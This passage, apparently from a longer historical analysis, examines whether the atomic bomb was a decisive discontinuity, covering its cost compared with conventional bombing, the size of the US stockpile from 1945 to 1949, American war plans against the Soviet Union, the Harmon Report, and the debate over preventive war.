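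AI Impacts also sorted its trends by how close the measure comes to what people want from the technology. It found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that come closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. The samples are small and not random, but the difference is what one would expect if people work hardest on the things they care about and find many small improvements there. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress generally becomes smoother as the measure gets closer to what people want.

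Explosive power per kilogram is only one measure of the bomb's improvement over earlier weapons. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, and the area it flattens grows with the square of the radius, so a 21,000-ton explosion flattens only about 760 times the area of a one-ton explosion. Fat Man flattened about 160 times as much area per tonne of bomb as one-ton TNT charges would have. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 500 times as many people per ton of bomb as the incendiaries dropped on Tokyo in March 1945. The gap per aircraft was about as wide, but the total death tolls were much closer. Explosive power per dollar hardly improved at first.

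The objection is partly right. The jump is very large on any measure that involves bomb weight or the number of aircraft, but it shrinks or disappears on measures of total damage or cost. Its military value depended on which of these quantities limited the attacker. American bombers could burn down Japanese cities without the new weapon. An air force that expected to lose most of its aircraft on the way would have gained more from a bomb that needed only one aircraft to get through. Grace makes a similar point about cost. Aircraft and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried, so including them might make the jump larger again. One of Christiano's readers proposed measuring the time taken to destroy each target, because a city that once took a whole campaign to destroy now took one mission.

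Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also makes it look bigger in a field that had been advancing slowly. Fat Man's factor was about 2,500 times that of the best chemical explosive. In computing, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a 2,500-fold gain would have been a jump of about 23 years. Another of Christiano's readers argued that a four-year lead in almost any important military technology would have changed the outcome of the Second World War. In this reader's view, fighters four years ahead of the enemy's would have controlled the air, and tanks four years ahead would have been nearly invulnerable. This may be exaggerated, since the winner also needs enough fighters and tanks. But the reader was right that a modest lead in a fast-moving field can matter a great deal in battle, and that a jump of 7,000 years in explosives does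 not by itself show that the bomb mattered more.

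## What the bomb cost, and why that matters

The atomic bomb released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT, but at first it released no more energy per dollar. Comparing the two is easier if we separate the entry cost, which a state must spend before it has its first working weapon, from the marginal cost of each additional weapon. The bomb's entry cost was about $2 billion in the money of the time. Its marginal cost was far lower, but nobody has a good figure for it.

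### Explosive power per dollar

AI Impacts estimated what various explosives cost for the same energy as a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 |
| TNT | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, with the project's cost spread over nine bombs | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

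AI Impacts calculated the marginal cost per ton by dividing the price of one bomb, $25 million or $335 million in 2014 dollars, by its force of 20,000 tons. For the average cost, it divided the whole project's $20 billion by 180,000 tons, the combined force of the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini. TNT cost 44 cents a pound, or about $5.20 in 2014 dollars, with 2,000 pounds to the ton. Ammonium nitrate, which manufacturers often mixed with TNT, cost only $1.18 a pound in 2014 dollars, but it takes about 2.4 tons of it to match a ton of TNT.

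On these figures, one more atomic bomb cost about 60 percent more than TNT of the same energy. With the project's cost included, a bomb cost more than ten times as much as the TNT.

The cost data are poor. The $25 million figure comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki mission, in which Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb cost. Sweeney guessed about $25 million, and Purnell told him to make sure they got their money's worth. As a rough check, Ord calculates that about a third of the project's spending up to the end of 1945 went on running the plants and laboratories, or some $70 million for each of the nine bombs. This overstates the marginal cost because it includes starting up the plants and the expensive uranium route, but it suggests that Sweeney's figure was not absurdly high.

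AI Impacts took its TNT price from a 1918 congressional hearing but seems to have treated it as a 1920 price. Consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so the TNT should cost nearer $14,000 a ton. This fits an earlier post by Grace, which compares a $25 million bomb with $21 million of TNT. (The post gives the bomb's force as 200 kilotons, evidently meaning 20.) The $111,000 average is probably too low, because converting the project's $1.89 billion at the same rate as the $25 million gives about $25 billion, or $141,000 a ton.

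More seriously, the comparison is between conventional explosive filler and complete nuclear weapons. A conventional bomb also needs a casing and a fuse, so AI Impacts accepts that it may have greatly underestimated the price of conventional explosives. It also lacks a long enough series of prices to measure a discontinuity. The safest conclusion is that the two kinds of explosive cost roughly the same for the same energy, ignoring the entry cost.

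The bomb was not a great bargain when it first appeared. Grace thinks this is probably because many small improvements had already made ordinary explosives cheap. She also considers a more general explanation, that people take up projects as soon as they become worthwhile, so someone will usually build a new technology before it becomes a great bargain. She rejects this explanation for the bomb because nobody had considered nuclear weapons and turned them down as too expensive. A few years earlier, even physicists generally did not think they were possible.

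### The cost of destroying a city

Delivering explosives to a target cost an air force far more than the explosives themselves. Ptak (2019), a dealer in old science books, reprints testimony Robert Oppenheimer gave to a Senate committee in December 1945. Oppenheimer had seen a figure of $10 for delivering a pound of explosive to the enemy. He did not know whether it was reliable, but thought it "surely not a crazy one." By Grace's figures, a pound of TNT cost about 50 cents in 1945 money. The explosive was then about a twentieth of the total, and most of the rest must have gone on bomb casings, aircraft, fuel, bases and crews.

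British figures give some support to Oppenheimer's. *Britain 1939-1945*, Fahey's doctoral thesis on the economic cost of strategic bombing, puts the cost of Britain's air offensive against Germany at £2.78 billion. Its figure of £2,911 per sortie is almost certainly a cost per ton of bombs, because dividing the total by £2,911 gives about 955,000, which is roughly the number of tons Bomber Command dropped, and it flew fewer than 400,000 sorties. At the wartime rate of about $4 to £1, that is a little over $5 per pound of bombs.

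At Oppenheimer's figure of $10 a pound, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have cost $400 million, or 16 times Sweeney's price for an atomic bomb. Senator Thomas Hart objected that the comparison was unfair because ordinary bombs spread their destruction over a wider area. Oppenheimer replied that he had partly allowed for this by counting the atomic bomb as only 10,000 tons. He thought atomic weapons were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage, and between 10 and 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed.

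Hart's objection was stronger than Oppenheimer's reply suggests. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage as the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, and that 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons could have matched the one at Nagasaki. At $10 a pound, these attacks would have cost about $42 million and $24 million. If an atomic bomb cost $25 million, the United States saved some money at Hiroshima and none at Nagasaki.

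The physicist William Shockley made a much more favourable estimate in a late 1945 paper for a group studying the control of atomic weapons. *William Shockley on the Economics of the "Atomic Bomb Art"* (Ptak, 2008) reports his figures as about $600,000 for each square mile destroyed by atomic bombing and $6.5 million by conventional bombing. The conventional figure looks right. In ten days of March 1945, B-29s dropped 9,373 tons on four Japanese cities and destroyed 31 square miles, at a cost of $6 million a square mile at Oppenheimer's rate.

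The atomic figure is harder to accept. The Hiroshima bomb flattened a little over four square miles, so Shockley's estimate implies a price of about $2.5 million a bomb, a tenth of Sweeney's figure. Oppenheimer's factor of more than 100 also implies a price below $4 million. Both men were better placed to know than Sweeney, a pilot, but Oppenheimer told the senators that he could not give an accurate cost, partly because he did not know it. They may have meant the cost of a bomb after some years of production. The bombs of 1945 probably cost between $2.5 million and $25 million each, which would make atomic bombing between no cheaper and about ten times cheaper per square mile.

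### Cost per death

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares the cost per death of atomic bombing and firebombing. He puts conventional bombing at about £5,000 per death, which he tentatively converts to $10,000, and assumes that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. He finds that the two methods cost about the same per death if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs made during the war.

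His figure for conventional bombing matches Fahey's £5,914 for every German civilian killed. That is about $24,000 at the wartime exchange rate, more than twice the dollar figure Christiano gives. The table shows the calculation for several cases in the money of the time, using Oppenheimer's $10 a pound for the attacks on Japan.

| Attack | Cost | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bombing of Germany | $11.2 billion | 470,000 | $24,000 |
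| Conventional bombing of Japanese cities | $2.1 billion | 230,000 | $9,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | $33 million | 100,000 | $330 |
| Both atomic bombs, with the whole American programme | $1.83 billion | 220,000 | $8,300 |
| One more atomic bomb at $25 million | $25 million | 100,000 | $250 |

Christiano's conclusion holds up fairly well. Even with its entire development cost charged to two attacks, the bomb's cost per death was in the same range as that of conventional bombing of Japan and lower than that of the British campaign. The table is rough, though. Its German deaths probably include people killed by American bombs, which would make the British cost per death too low. The 230,000 deaths from conventional bombing of Japan are the Bombing Survey's total for all air attacks minus its figure for the atomic bombs, which was only 100,000 for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. Using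 that figure raises the atomic bombs' cost per death to about $18,000.

The Tokyo raid, which *Improvised Destruction* (Ralph, 2023) describes as the start of the firebombing campaign, cost about as much per death as one additional atomic bomb. This counts against the view that the bomb made killing cheap for the first time. But the Survey found that no later raid on a city was as destructive, and excluding Tokyo raises the cost per death of conventional bombing in Japan to about $16,000.

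Surprise seems to have greatly increased the number of deaths. A later raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama in under an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people. Atomic attacks might also have become less deadly as people learned to expect them. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 100,000 people, but only some 400 were inside when the bomb fell, because the alarm had not worked properly. Nearly all of them survived, so Christiano's figure of 100,000 deaths per bomb may be too high for later attacks.

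### Aircraft, crews and the B-29

The bomb compares better with conventional bombing once aircraft and crews are counted, as Grace expected. Matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s, which cost about $600,000 each, or some $130 million in all, and would have carried about 2,400 airmen. An atomic attack needed one B-29 to carry the bomb and a few more to check the weather and observe.

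Those 220 aircraft could be used again, so the number the atomic bomb saved depended on the enemy's defences. In the March fire raids, the United States lost 22 B-29s in 1,595 sorties, or 1.4 percent. At that rate, a conventional attack equal to Hiroshima would have lost three aircraft and about 33 men. Against defences that shot down one bomber in ten, it would have lost 22 aircraft and about 240 men. The Survey concluded that the atomic bomb multiplied one bomber's destructive power by between 50 and 250, depending on the target, but added that the attacker still needed control of the air and enough bombs.

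The B-29 cost about $3 billion to design and produce, by the usual estimate, which is over 50% more than the Manhattan Project. For delivery, Ord's total for the bomb includes only the cost of adapting the aircraft and training crews for atomic missions. This is reasonable because the Army Air Forces wanted the B-29 for ordinary bombing anyway. A rival with no long-range bomber would have had to pay for one as well, which could have more than doubled its total cost.

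The comparison also shows that a huge budget alone does not produce a sudden jump in power. The B-29 was better than earlier bombers, but it was not thousands of years ahead of them. According to Ord, the United States spent $5.7 billion on tanks during the war and $5.3 billion on clothing, each about three times what it spent on the bomb.

### Four years to build, four more to overtake

Christiano guessed that it took about four years to make nuclear weapons and another four for them to "substantially overtake" conventional explosives, and he asked readers to correct him. The first figure fits the history if counted from late 1941, when the American government began to take the bomb seriously. The bomb took six and a half years if counted from the discovery of fission.

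For the second four years, Christiano relies on the stockpile growing to more than 100 bombs by 1950. A hundred bombs at $25 million each would cost $2.5 billion. Adding about $2 billion for the original project brings the average to $45 million a bomb, or $450 per death on his assumptions, which is less than a twentieth of his figure for conventional bombing. His claim therefore holds for destruction but not for explosive energy, since $45 million spent on TNT would still buy twice as much energy.

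There is little direct evidence for the date. *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings study quoted by AI Impacts, says that by 1950 American forces had adopted nuclear weapons partly because they seemed to give "a bigger bang for a buck", but that nobody had ever validated this. Costs clearly fell a long way eventually. The $400 a ton in the first table comes from a plan for 3,000 weapons at $20 million each, and is about one twenty-sixth of the price of TNT. This figure is uncertain, because some of those weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

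### What each cost did to the competition

The entry cost limited who could compete. One of Christiano's readers thought that Germany would probably have built a bomb too if refining fissile material had not been such a huge task. Ord compares the decision to pursue a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government had to commit itself without knowing even roughly how much would be enough. Elite scientists were also in short supply. Scientific work took only about 8 percent of the budget, but Ord doubts that any country could have found many more of them during the war.

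A high entry cost does not keep everyone out, however. Another reader pointed out that the Soviet Union could direct people and resources to a bomb on a vast scale despite its weaker economy. A follower can also spend less than the pioneer did. The United States built plants for both uranium and plutonium because it did not know which would work. By Ord's breakdown, a plutonium-only programme would have cost about 60 percent less. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later developed working centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

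Once the plants existed, the United States could easily afford another bomb. It was spending about $200 million a day on the war, so a $25 million bomb cost as much as three hours of fighting. But it could not have had twice as many bombs in August 1945 at any price, because the plants produced fissile material at a fixed rate and new plants would have taken years to build. So even when a low marginal cost makes a large arsenal affordable, production capacity determines how soon a state can have it.

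Whether a new weapon replaces an old one depends on their relative cost and supply. In 1945 the atomic bomb added to conventional bombing without replacing it. The Air Forces planned to raise the tonnage dropped on Japan from 42,700 tons in July to 115,000 a month. At Oppenheimer's rate, a month of bombing at that level would have cost $2.3 billion, more than the entire Manhattan Project. The seven atomic bombs that the United States expected to have by November would have done about as much damage as four days of the planned conventional bombing.

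## What the American arsenal could do to the Soviet Union, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union was a much harder target than Japan. Its army was intact, its cities and factories were spread over a vast territory, and it did not depend on imports that a navy could cut off. Paul Christiano nonetheless thinks that the four-year American lead in nuclear weapons was probably decisive, and that the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. He guesses that a two-year lead would not have been enough. The American government has since declassified many of its records from the period, so we can compare this claim with the forces the United States actually had.

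### The stockpile

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives a stockpile total for each year. Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) treats it as the official record for the years up to 1961. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
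|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The two series are compatible. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the department's figures for that year and the next, rounded up, so Gartner's figures look like year-end estimates based on counts taken around midyear. This fits other evidence that in June 1948 the United States had components for about 50 Nagasaki-type plutonium bombs and two uranium bombs.

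Three years into its monopoly, the United States had about 50 bombs. It added 120 more in the following year and had fewer than 200 when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so most of the arsenal existed only for the last few months of the monopoly.

Very few people knew how small the stockpile was. In July 1947 the officers who wrote the war plans assumed they would have between 100 and 200 bombs, but the real number was about 13. President Truman was shocked when he learned the number.

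### Assembly, aircraft and crews

The stockpile consisted of components, which trained teams had to assemble shortly before use. In April 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs but had assembled none. A good team needed two days for each bomb, but the men who had done the work during the war had gone back to civilian life. The Army formed its first new assembly unit in August 1947, a second that December and a third in March 1948. Three units would have needed about a month to assemble 50 bombs. They would have had to work abroad, because the plan was to fly the components to forward bases in transport aircraft.

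Only B-29s modified under the code name Silverplate could carry the plutonium bomb. The Air Force had received 65 of them, and 32 were in working order at the start of 1948. All 32 belonged to one group, based at Roswell, New Mexico. Only six crews were qualified to fly atomic missions, though the Air Force had enough trained men to form another fourteen in an emergency. Each aircraft carried one bomb, so six crews could have attacked with six bombs at a time, and for a while there were more bombs than crews.

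Up to a fifth of the Soviet cities on the target list were too far away for a B-29 to reach and return, even from foreign bases. Attacking them would have meant losing the aircraft and probably the crew. The longer-range B-36 began to enter service in 1948 but could not yet carry atomic bombs, and the first tankers for refuelling B-29s in flight arrived only late that year. The propeller-driven B-29 would also have had to fly past jet fighters.

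The rest of the bomber force was in poor condition too. In May 1947 the Air Force ordered 101 B-29s to make a practice attack on New York, and 30 of them could not take off because of mechanical faults.

### The Dayton exercise

In October 1948 Lieutenant General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force. In January 1949 he tested it by ordering a simulated attack on Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, near Dayton, Ohio.

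LeMay made the conditions resemble a real war. Crews usually practised at 10,000 to 15,000 feet, where they did not need oxygen masks or pressurised cabins. He sent them in at 30,000 feet, at night, and made them find the target by radar. Their maps of Dayton dated from 1938 but were still better than their maps of the Soviet Union.

Freezing rain stopped many of the aircraft from flying. On others, the equipment or crew performed badly in the cold at high altitude, and thunderstorms and reflections from the ground confused the radar. "Not one airplane finished that mission as briefed," LeMay said. In 303 simulated bomb runs, two thirds of the bombs would have landed more than 7,000 feet from the target, and the average miss was 10,000 feet.

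The Hiroshima bomb flattened an area equal to a circle with a radius of about 6,000 feet, so at least two thirds of the Dayton bombs would have left the target outside the area of heaviest destruction. Aim would have mattered less against a city the size of Moscow, where a bomb that missed its aiming point by two miles would still have hit part of the city. But most targets were smaller than Moscow, and a plan that relied on destroying particular refineries or factories needed far better aim. The bombers in the exercise also faced no enemy fire or radar jamming.

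### The war plans

The Joint Chiefs' planners wrote a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. They thought such a war could start only by miscalculation, and in every plan they assumed that it would open with a huge Soviet offensive.

The first war plan, Pincher, dates from March 1946. The planners estimated that within sixty days of mobilising, the Soviet Union could have 270 divisions in Europe, 42 in the Middle East and 49 in the Far East. They did not expect to hold the Rhine for long and proposed retreating to the Pyrenees while bombers attacked from Britain and elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes an atomic air offensive as part of Pincher, but the plan did not depend on atomic bombs. The planners also knew too little about the Soviet Union to analyse the targets in detail.

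In July 1947 a planning committee proposed dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow and three on Leningrad. The committee expected the attack to kill or injure about a million people and thought the Soviet Union might well ask for peace. This was the most optimistic forecast of the series, and the plan required more than twice as many bombs as existed.

Broiler, which the planners presented in March 1948, relied much more heavily on atomic weapons. They now estimated that the Soviet Union had 245 divisions and expected it to overrun most of Europe in 45 days. Bombers flying from Britain, Okinawa and Karachi would attack about twenty Soviet cities. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, disliked the plan because he was not sure that anyone would authorise the use of the bomb. The navy's chief, Admiral Denfeld, objected to giving up Western Europe. The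 board responsible for military supplies had already reported that the plan needed resources that did not exist.

American, British and Canadian officers revised the Broiler war plan into Halfmoon in April 1948. The bombers would use bases around Cairo and the Suez Canal instead of Karachi, and the air plan called for dropping 50 atomic bombs on 20 cities, which would have used up the whole stockpile. Halfmoon still included a withdrawal from the Rhine.

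In January 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved an updated version, Trojan, with 133 bombs for 70 cities. If the stockpile grew steadily between the official counts, the United States then had about 120 bombs, about a dozen too few, and would have had enough by March. By then the main obstacle had shifted from the supply of bombs to the ability to carry out the plan. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, reported that the Air Force did not have the means to do its part, and the heads of the Army and Navy said much the same about theirs.

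Offtackle followed later in 1949. It required 292 atomic bombs and 246,900 tons of conventional bombs, which the planners thought would completely destroy 85 percent of the industrial targets. For the first time, they aimed to stop a Soviet advance at the Rhine. They did not expect to succeed, because that would take at least eighteen divisions and the Western allies had ten in West Germany. If the defense failed, the allies would retreat and later invade Europe again, as the Allies had done in 1944.

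| Plan | Atomic bombs wanted | Cities or target areas | Approximate stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee proposal, July 1947 | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Halfmoon, spring 1948 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Trojan, January 1949 | 133 | 70 | 120 |
| Offtackle, late 1949 | 292 | 123 | 235 |

The United States did not have 292 bombs until the middle of 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Its bombers could have flown about 2,000 sorties in the first two months of a war, a third of the number that Offtackle required. At the end of 1949 the Air Force expected to lose 35 percent of its bombers in night attacks and half in daytime attacks, compared with 1.4 percent in the March 1945 fire raids. The planners still thought they could deliver the 292 bombs, but the force would have been too weak afterwards to attack again.

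None of the plans aimed at domination, and they covered the opening of a war but not how it would end. Broiler's planners had no political instructions and assumed that the aim was to push the Soviet Union back to its 1939 borders. By the time of Offtackle, the National Security Council had told the Joint Chiefs that they would not have to force an unconditional surrender or occupy the country.

### The Harmon Report

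James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that bombing could win a war and wanted some assurance that it could before he spent large sums on bombers. At his request, the Joint Chiefs appointed a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Harmon's study was the first systematic attempt to estimate what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union and how far it would go toward deciding the war.

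Harmon, Rice and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949) that Trojan's atomic offensive would not by itself "bring about capitulation, destroy the roots of Communism" or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' control. They expected the bombing to convince most of the population that Soviet propaganda was true and make them more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

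The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties, and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. The Soviet Union could repair some of this damage unless further attacks followed. The war with Germany had killed ten times as many Soviet people as the committee forecast.

Fuel was the Soviet Union's weakest point. The committee calculated that the bombs would probably knock out about three quarters of its oil refining and all of its high-octane aviation fuel production. Once stocks ran low, the army would lose much of its mobility and the air force would have to cut back most operations, though it could save enough fuel to keep defending against bombers. Electricity generation would hardly suffer. Steel production would fall by nearly half, but this would take longer to affect the fighting.

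These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target area. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If the errors at Dayton followed a bell curve, half the bombs there fell within about 9,000 feet, and only about 7 percent within 3,000. The committee also estimated the effect of fewer bombs arriving, and found that a quarter of them would do about a quarter of the damage. Unlike a single bomb, a bombing campaign does not seem to have had a threshold, at least in the committee's estimates of physical damage.

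The committee's conclusions about Soviet morale are less certain than its conclusions about Soviet refineries. The Joint Chiefs called the psychological conclusions informed opinion on a controversial matter, and Japan had recently surrendered soon after atomic attacks. The committee also thought that bombing would cause a psychological crisis, which the Allies could exploit if their armies and propaganda followed up quickly. It described the atomic bomb as the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and wanted to be able to deliver as many as possible early in a war. Hostility to the weapon therefore does not explain why the committee, even assuming perfect delivery, did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender.

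Its conclusion about Soviet atomic plants may matter even more for Christiano's claim. The planners had reserved some bombs for these plants. Three months before the Soviet test, Harmon and colleagues found that too little was known about the plants to assign any bombs to them, so the United States did not know where to aim if it wanted to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. They also found no evidence that the attacks on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet programme by accident.

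### If wartime production had continued

All these figures describe a country that had sent most of its forces home. In early 1945 the American army had 8.3 million soldiers, 3 million of them in Europe. By June 1947 it had fewer than a million soldiers and only one division in Europe. One defender of Christiano's view argues that the fair test is therefore what the United States could have done if it had used its lead in 1945, when its troops met the Soviet army in Germany.

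In that case, the plants would have kept producing bombs at the wartime rate or faster. The assembly teams and bomber crews would have stayed together, and the factories would have gone on modifying B-29s. American fighters would have fought for control of the air, as they had over Germany, before the atomic bombers went in. The United States would have stopped sending the Soviet Union the aircraft and supplies it had relied on against Germany. On this view, the goal would have been to make the Soviet government surrender, which takes much less than destroying the country. Destroying the capital and the main centres of war production might have been enough, and even the 1948 stockpile would have sufficed if the Air Force had kept it ready. The United States would not have needed to control every town afterwards, as long as no government could oppose it.

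The argument is strongest on the number of bombs. On 30 July 1945 Groves told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December, with a marked increase early in 1946. If production had stayed at seven a month, the United States would have had about 60 bombs by mid-1946, 145 a year later and 230 by mid-1948, compared with the 9, 13 and 50 it actually had. It would have had enough bombs for Trojan in the spring of 1947, nearly two years early.

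The government could also have afforded seven bombs a month without keeping millions of men in uniform. Sweeney guessed that each bomb cost $25 million. At that price, seven a month would have cost $2.1 billion a year, about 15 percent of the defence budget for 1950.

Groves's forecast was probably too optimistic, though. Radiation made the graphite in the Hanford reactors swell, and in March 1946 the operators shut down one of the three to preserve it, so some of the fall in production after the war had a technical cause. A government at war might have run the reactors harder and built new ones sooner, but the new ones would have taken time. New bomb designs eventually helped by making better use of scarce material. In tests in the spring of 1948, one of the new bombs exploded with the force of 37,000 tons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Nagasaki bomb.

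Demobilisation was also the main cause of the shortage of aircraft and crews, which a country still at war could have corrected. Soviet air defence is harder to judge. Jet fighters reached Soviet units in large numbers only near the end of the monopoly, so an attack in 1946 or 1947 would have met weaker opposition than the planners expected in 1949. A large force of ordinary bombers could have hidden the few that carried atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union built most of its own aircraft, so the end of American aid would not have left it defenceless. The bombers would also have had to fly much farther over enemy territory than they had over Japan, often without fighter escorts. In October 1948 Admiral Denfeld told a Senate committee that the Navy had "honest and sincere misgivings" about whether the Air Force could carry out such an attack. He was defending his own service's budget, but LeMay's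 exercise three months later gave his doubts some support.

More bombs would have done little to fix the lack of intelligence. Planners had turned to attacking whole cities partly because they did not know where the factories were. Even for Offtackle, an Air Force briefing reported that the bombers could strike only 60 of the 123 target areas with the information they had. Reconnaissance aircraft would have had to find the rest during the war. If the United States had been fighting since 1945, it could have begun these flights years earlier, though it would have lost aircraft on them.

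The largest problem is that the Soviet Union would have reacted. It reduced its own army after 1945, and would have had no reason to do so if the Americans had stayed mobilised and started threatening it. Groves warned planners after the war that destroying a country's industry would not affect the outcome, which makes sense if its armies can fight from existing stocks. An American army of 3 million in Europe might have held the Rhine, which would have removed the Soviet Union's best means of retaliation. But holding the Rhine would also have meant another great land war, with the atomic bomb as one weapon among several.

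It seems plausible that a fully mobilised United States could have forced serious concessions from the Soviet Union by 1947 or 1948. With the forces it actually had, it probably could not have done so before 1949, when only months of its monopoly remained. Even with full mobilisation, a Soviet agreement to stop work on the bomb would have been worth little without inspectors or troops inside the country to check it. Getting them there would have required the kind of surrender that Harmon's committee did not expect 133 bombs to produce.

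## Why the monopoly was not turned into control

The argument's last premise is that the leading state is able and willing to use its lead before rivals catch up. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, and historians have found no record of an American ultimatum backed by the bomb. Some well-known people at the time thought the United States should go further.

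### The case for preventive war

A preventive war is one a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the 1940s its supporters argued that war with the Soviet Union was likely sooner or later, and would do far less harm while only the United States had atomic bombs. Suppose a later war would kill ten times as many people as an immediate one. Attacking now would then save lives on average if the chance of the later war was above 10 percent, provided the attack removed that chance.

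The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a surprising supporter of this reasoning, since he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He wanted a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States and its allies form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified, and he wrote that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." In December 1947 he suggested telling the Soviet Union to join or face war, and said he was inclined to think it would give in.

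*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and finds none that calls for war regardless of what the Soviet Union did. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell said he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to establish a world empire. He became more pessimistic after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he still supported the threat of war but did "not think the Russians will yield without war."

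A talk at Westminster School in November 1948 did most to give Russell his reputation as an advocate of preventive war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there and later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. According to the published report, Russell compared war before the Soviet bomb, war after it, and submission, and clearly preferred the first. But he said these were the alternatives only "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in".

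The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, concludes that Russell did not advocate preventive war, because he wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did advocate it. Lackey had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding that a state give up its sovereignty is hardly different from a decision to attack. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist.

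Blitz seems right about what Russell wanted. But Russell's policy required a country ready to fight, as he admitted in 1959: "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He assumed the war would be short, whereas Harmon's committee expected the Soviet Union to keep fighting after losing much of its industry.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, went further than Russell and named no concession that would have made an attack unnecessary. The usual evidence is the remark "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces it to a 1957 article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine, published shortly after von Neumann's death. Blair dated the remark to 1950, after the American monopoly had ended. The quotation is therefore second-hand, and it is better evidence of von Neumann's attitude than of a worked-out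 case for using the monopoly.

The planners of Broiler and Trojan assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, so Perkins's description of them as plans for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union is misleading.

### Why the government rejected it

President Truman was reluctant to rely on the bomb even for defence. When officers briefed him on the Halfmoon plan in May 1948, he asked for an alternative that did not use atomic weapons. He thought an international agreement might outlaw them, or the American people might not allow their use "for aggressive purposes." According to an account in CrimeReads, he often said he had ordered the use of atomic weapons once and never wanted to do so again.

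President Truman's request for a non-atomic war plan alarmed officials who knew how few conventional forces the country had left. Secretary of State George Marshall complained that the United States was "playing with fire while we have nothing with which to put it out." Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a decision on whether the country would use atomic weapons in a war. In July Defense Secretary Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs to disregard the president's request.

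The National Security Council, a group of the president's senior advisers on foreign and military policy, answered Royall in September with a paper known as NSC 30. NSC 30 instructed the armed forces to plan for the use of atomic weapons but left the president to decide whether and when to use them, without settling either question in advance. The council feared that a public debate would raise a moral question before Americans could see what was at stake, and that any sign of hesitation would reach Soviet officials and encourage them to attack. NSC 30 dealt with what to do once a war had begun and contained no plan for using the bomb to extract concessions in peacetime.

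Public opinion did not always rule out using the bomb. George Allen, the assistant secretary of state for public affairs, thought the public might even force a reluctant president to use it. In his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (1948), he predicted that the public would not accept American casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. His view is compatible with Truman's, because people who oppose starting a war may still want to use every weapon once they are in one.

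The fullest official rejection of preventive war came in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of policy towards the Soviet Union, in April 1950, seven months after the Soviet atomic test. The council estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. According to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Joint Chiefs thought that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe, except possibly Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. A long war to free the occupied countries would have done terrible damage to the people the United States wanted to protect. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against an atomic attack by invading Western Europe, even before it had atomic bombs of its own.

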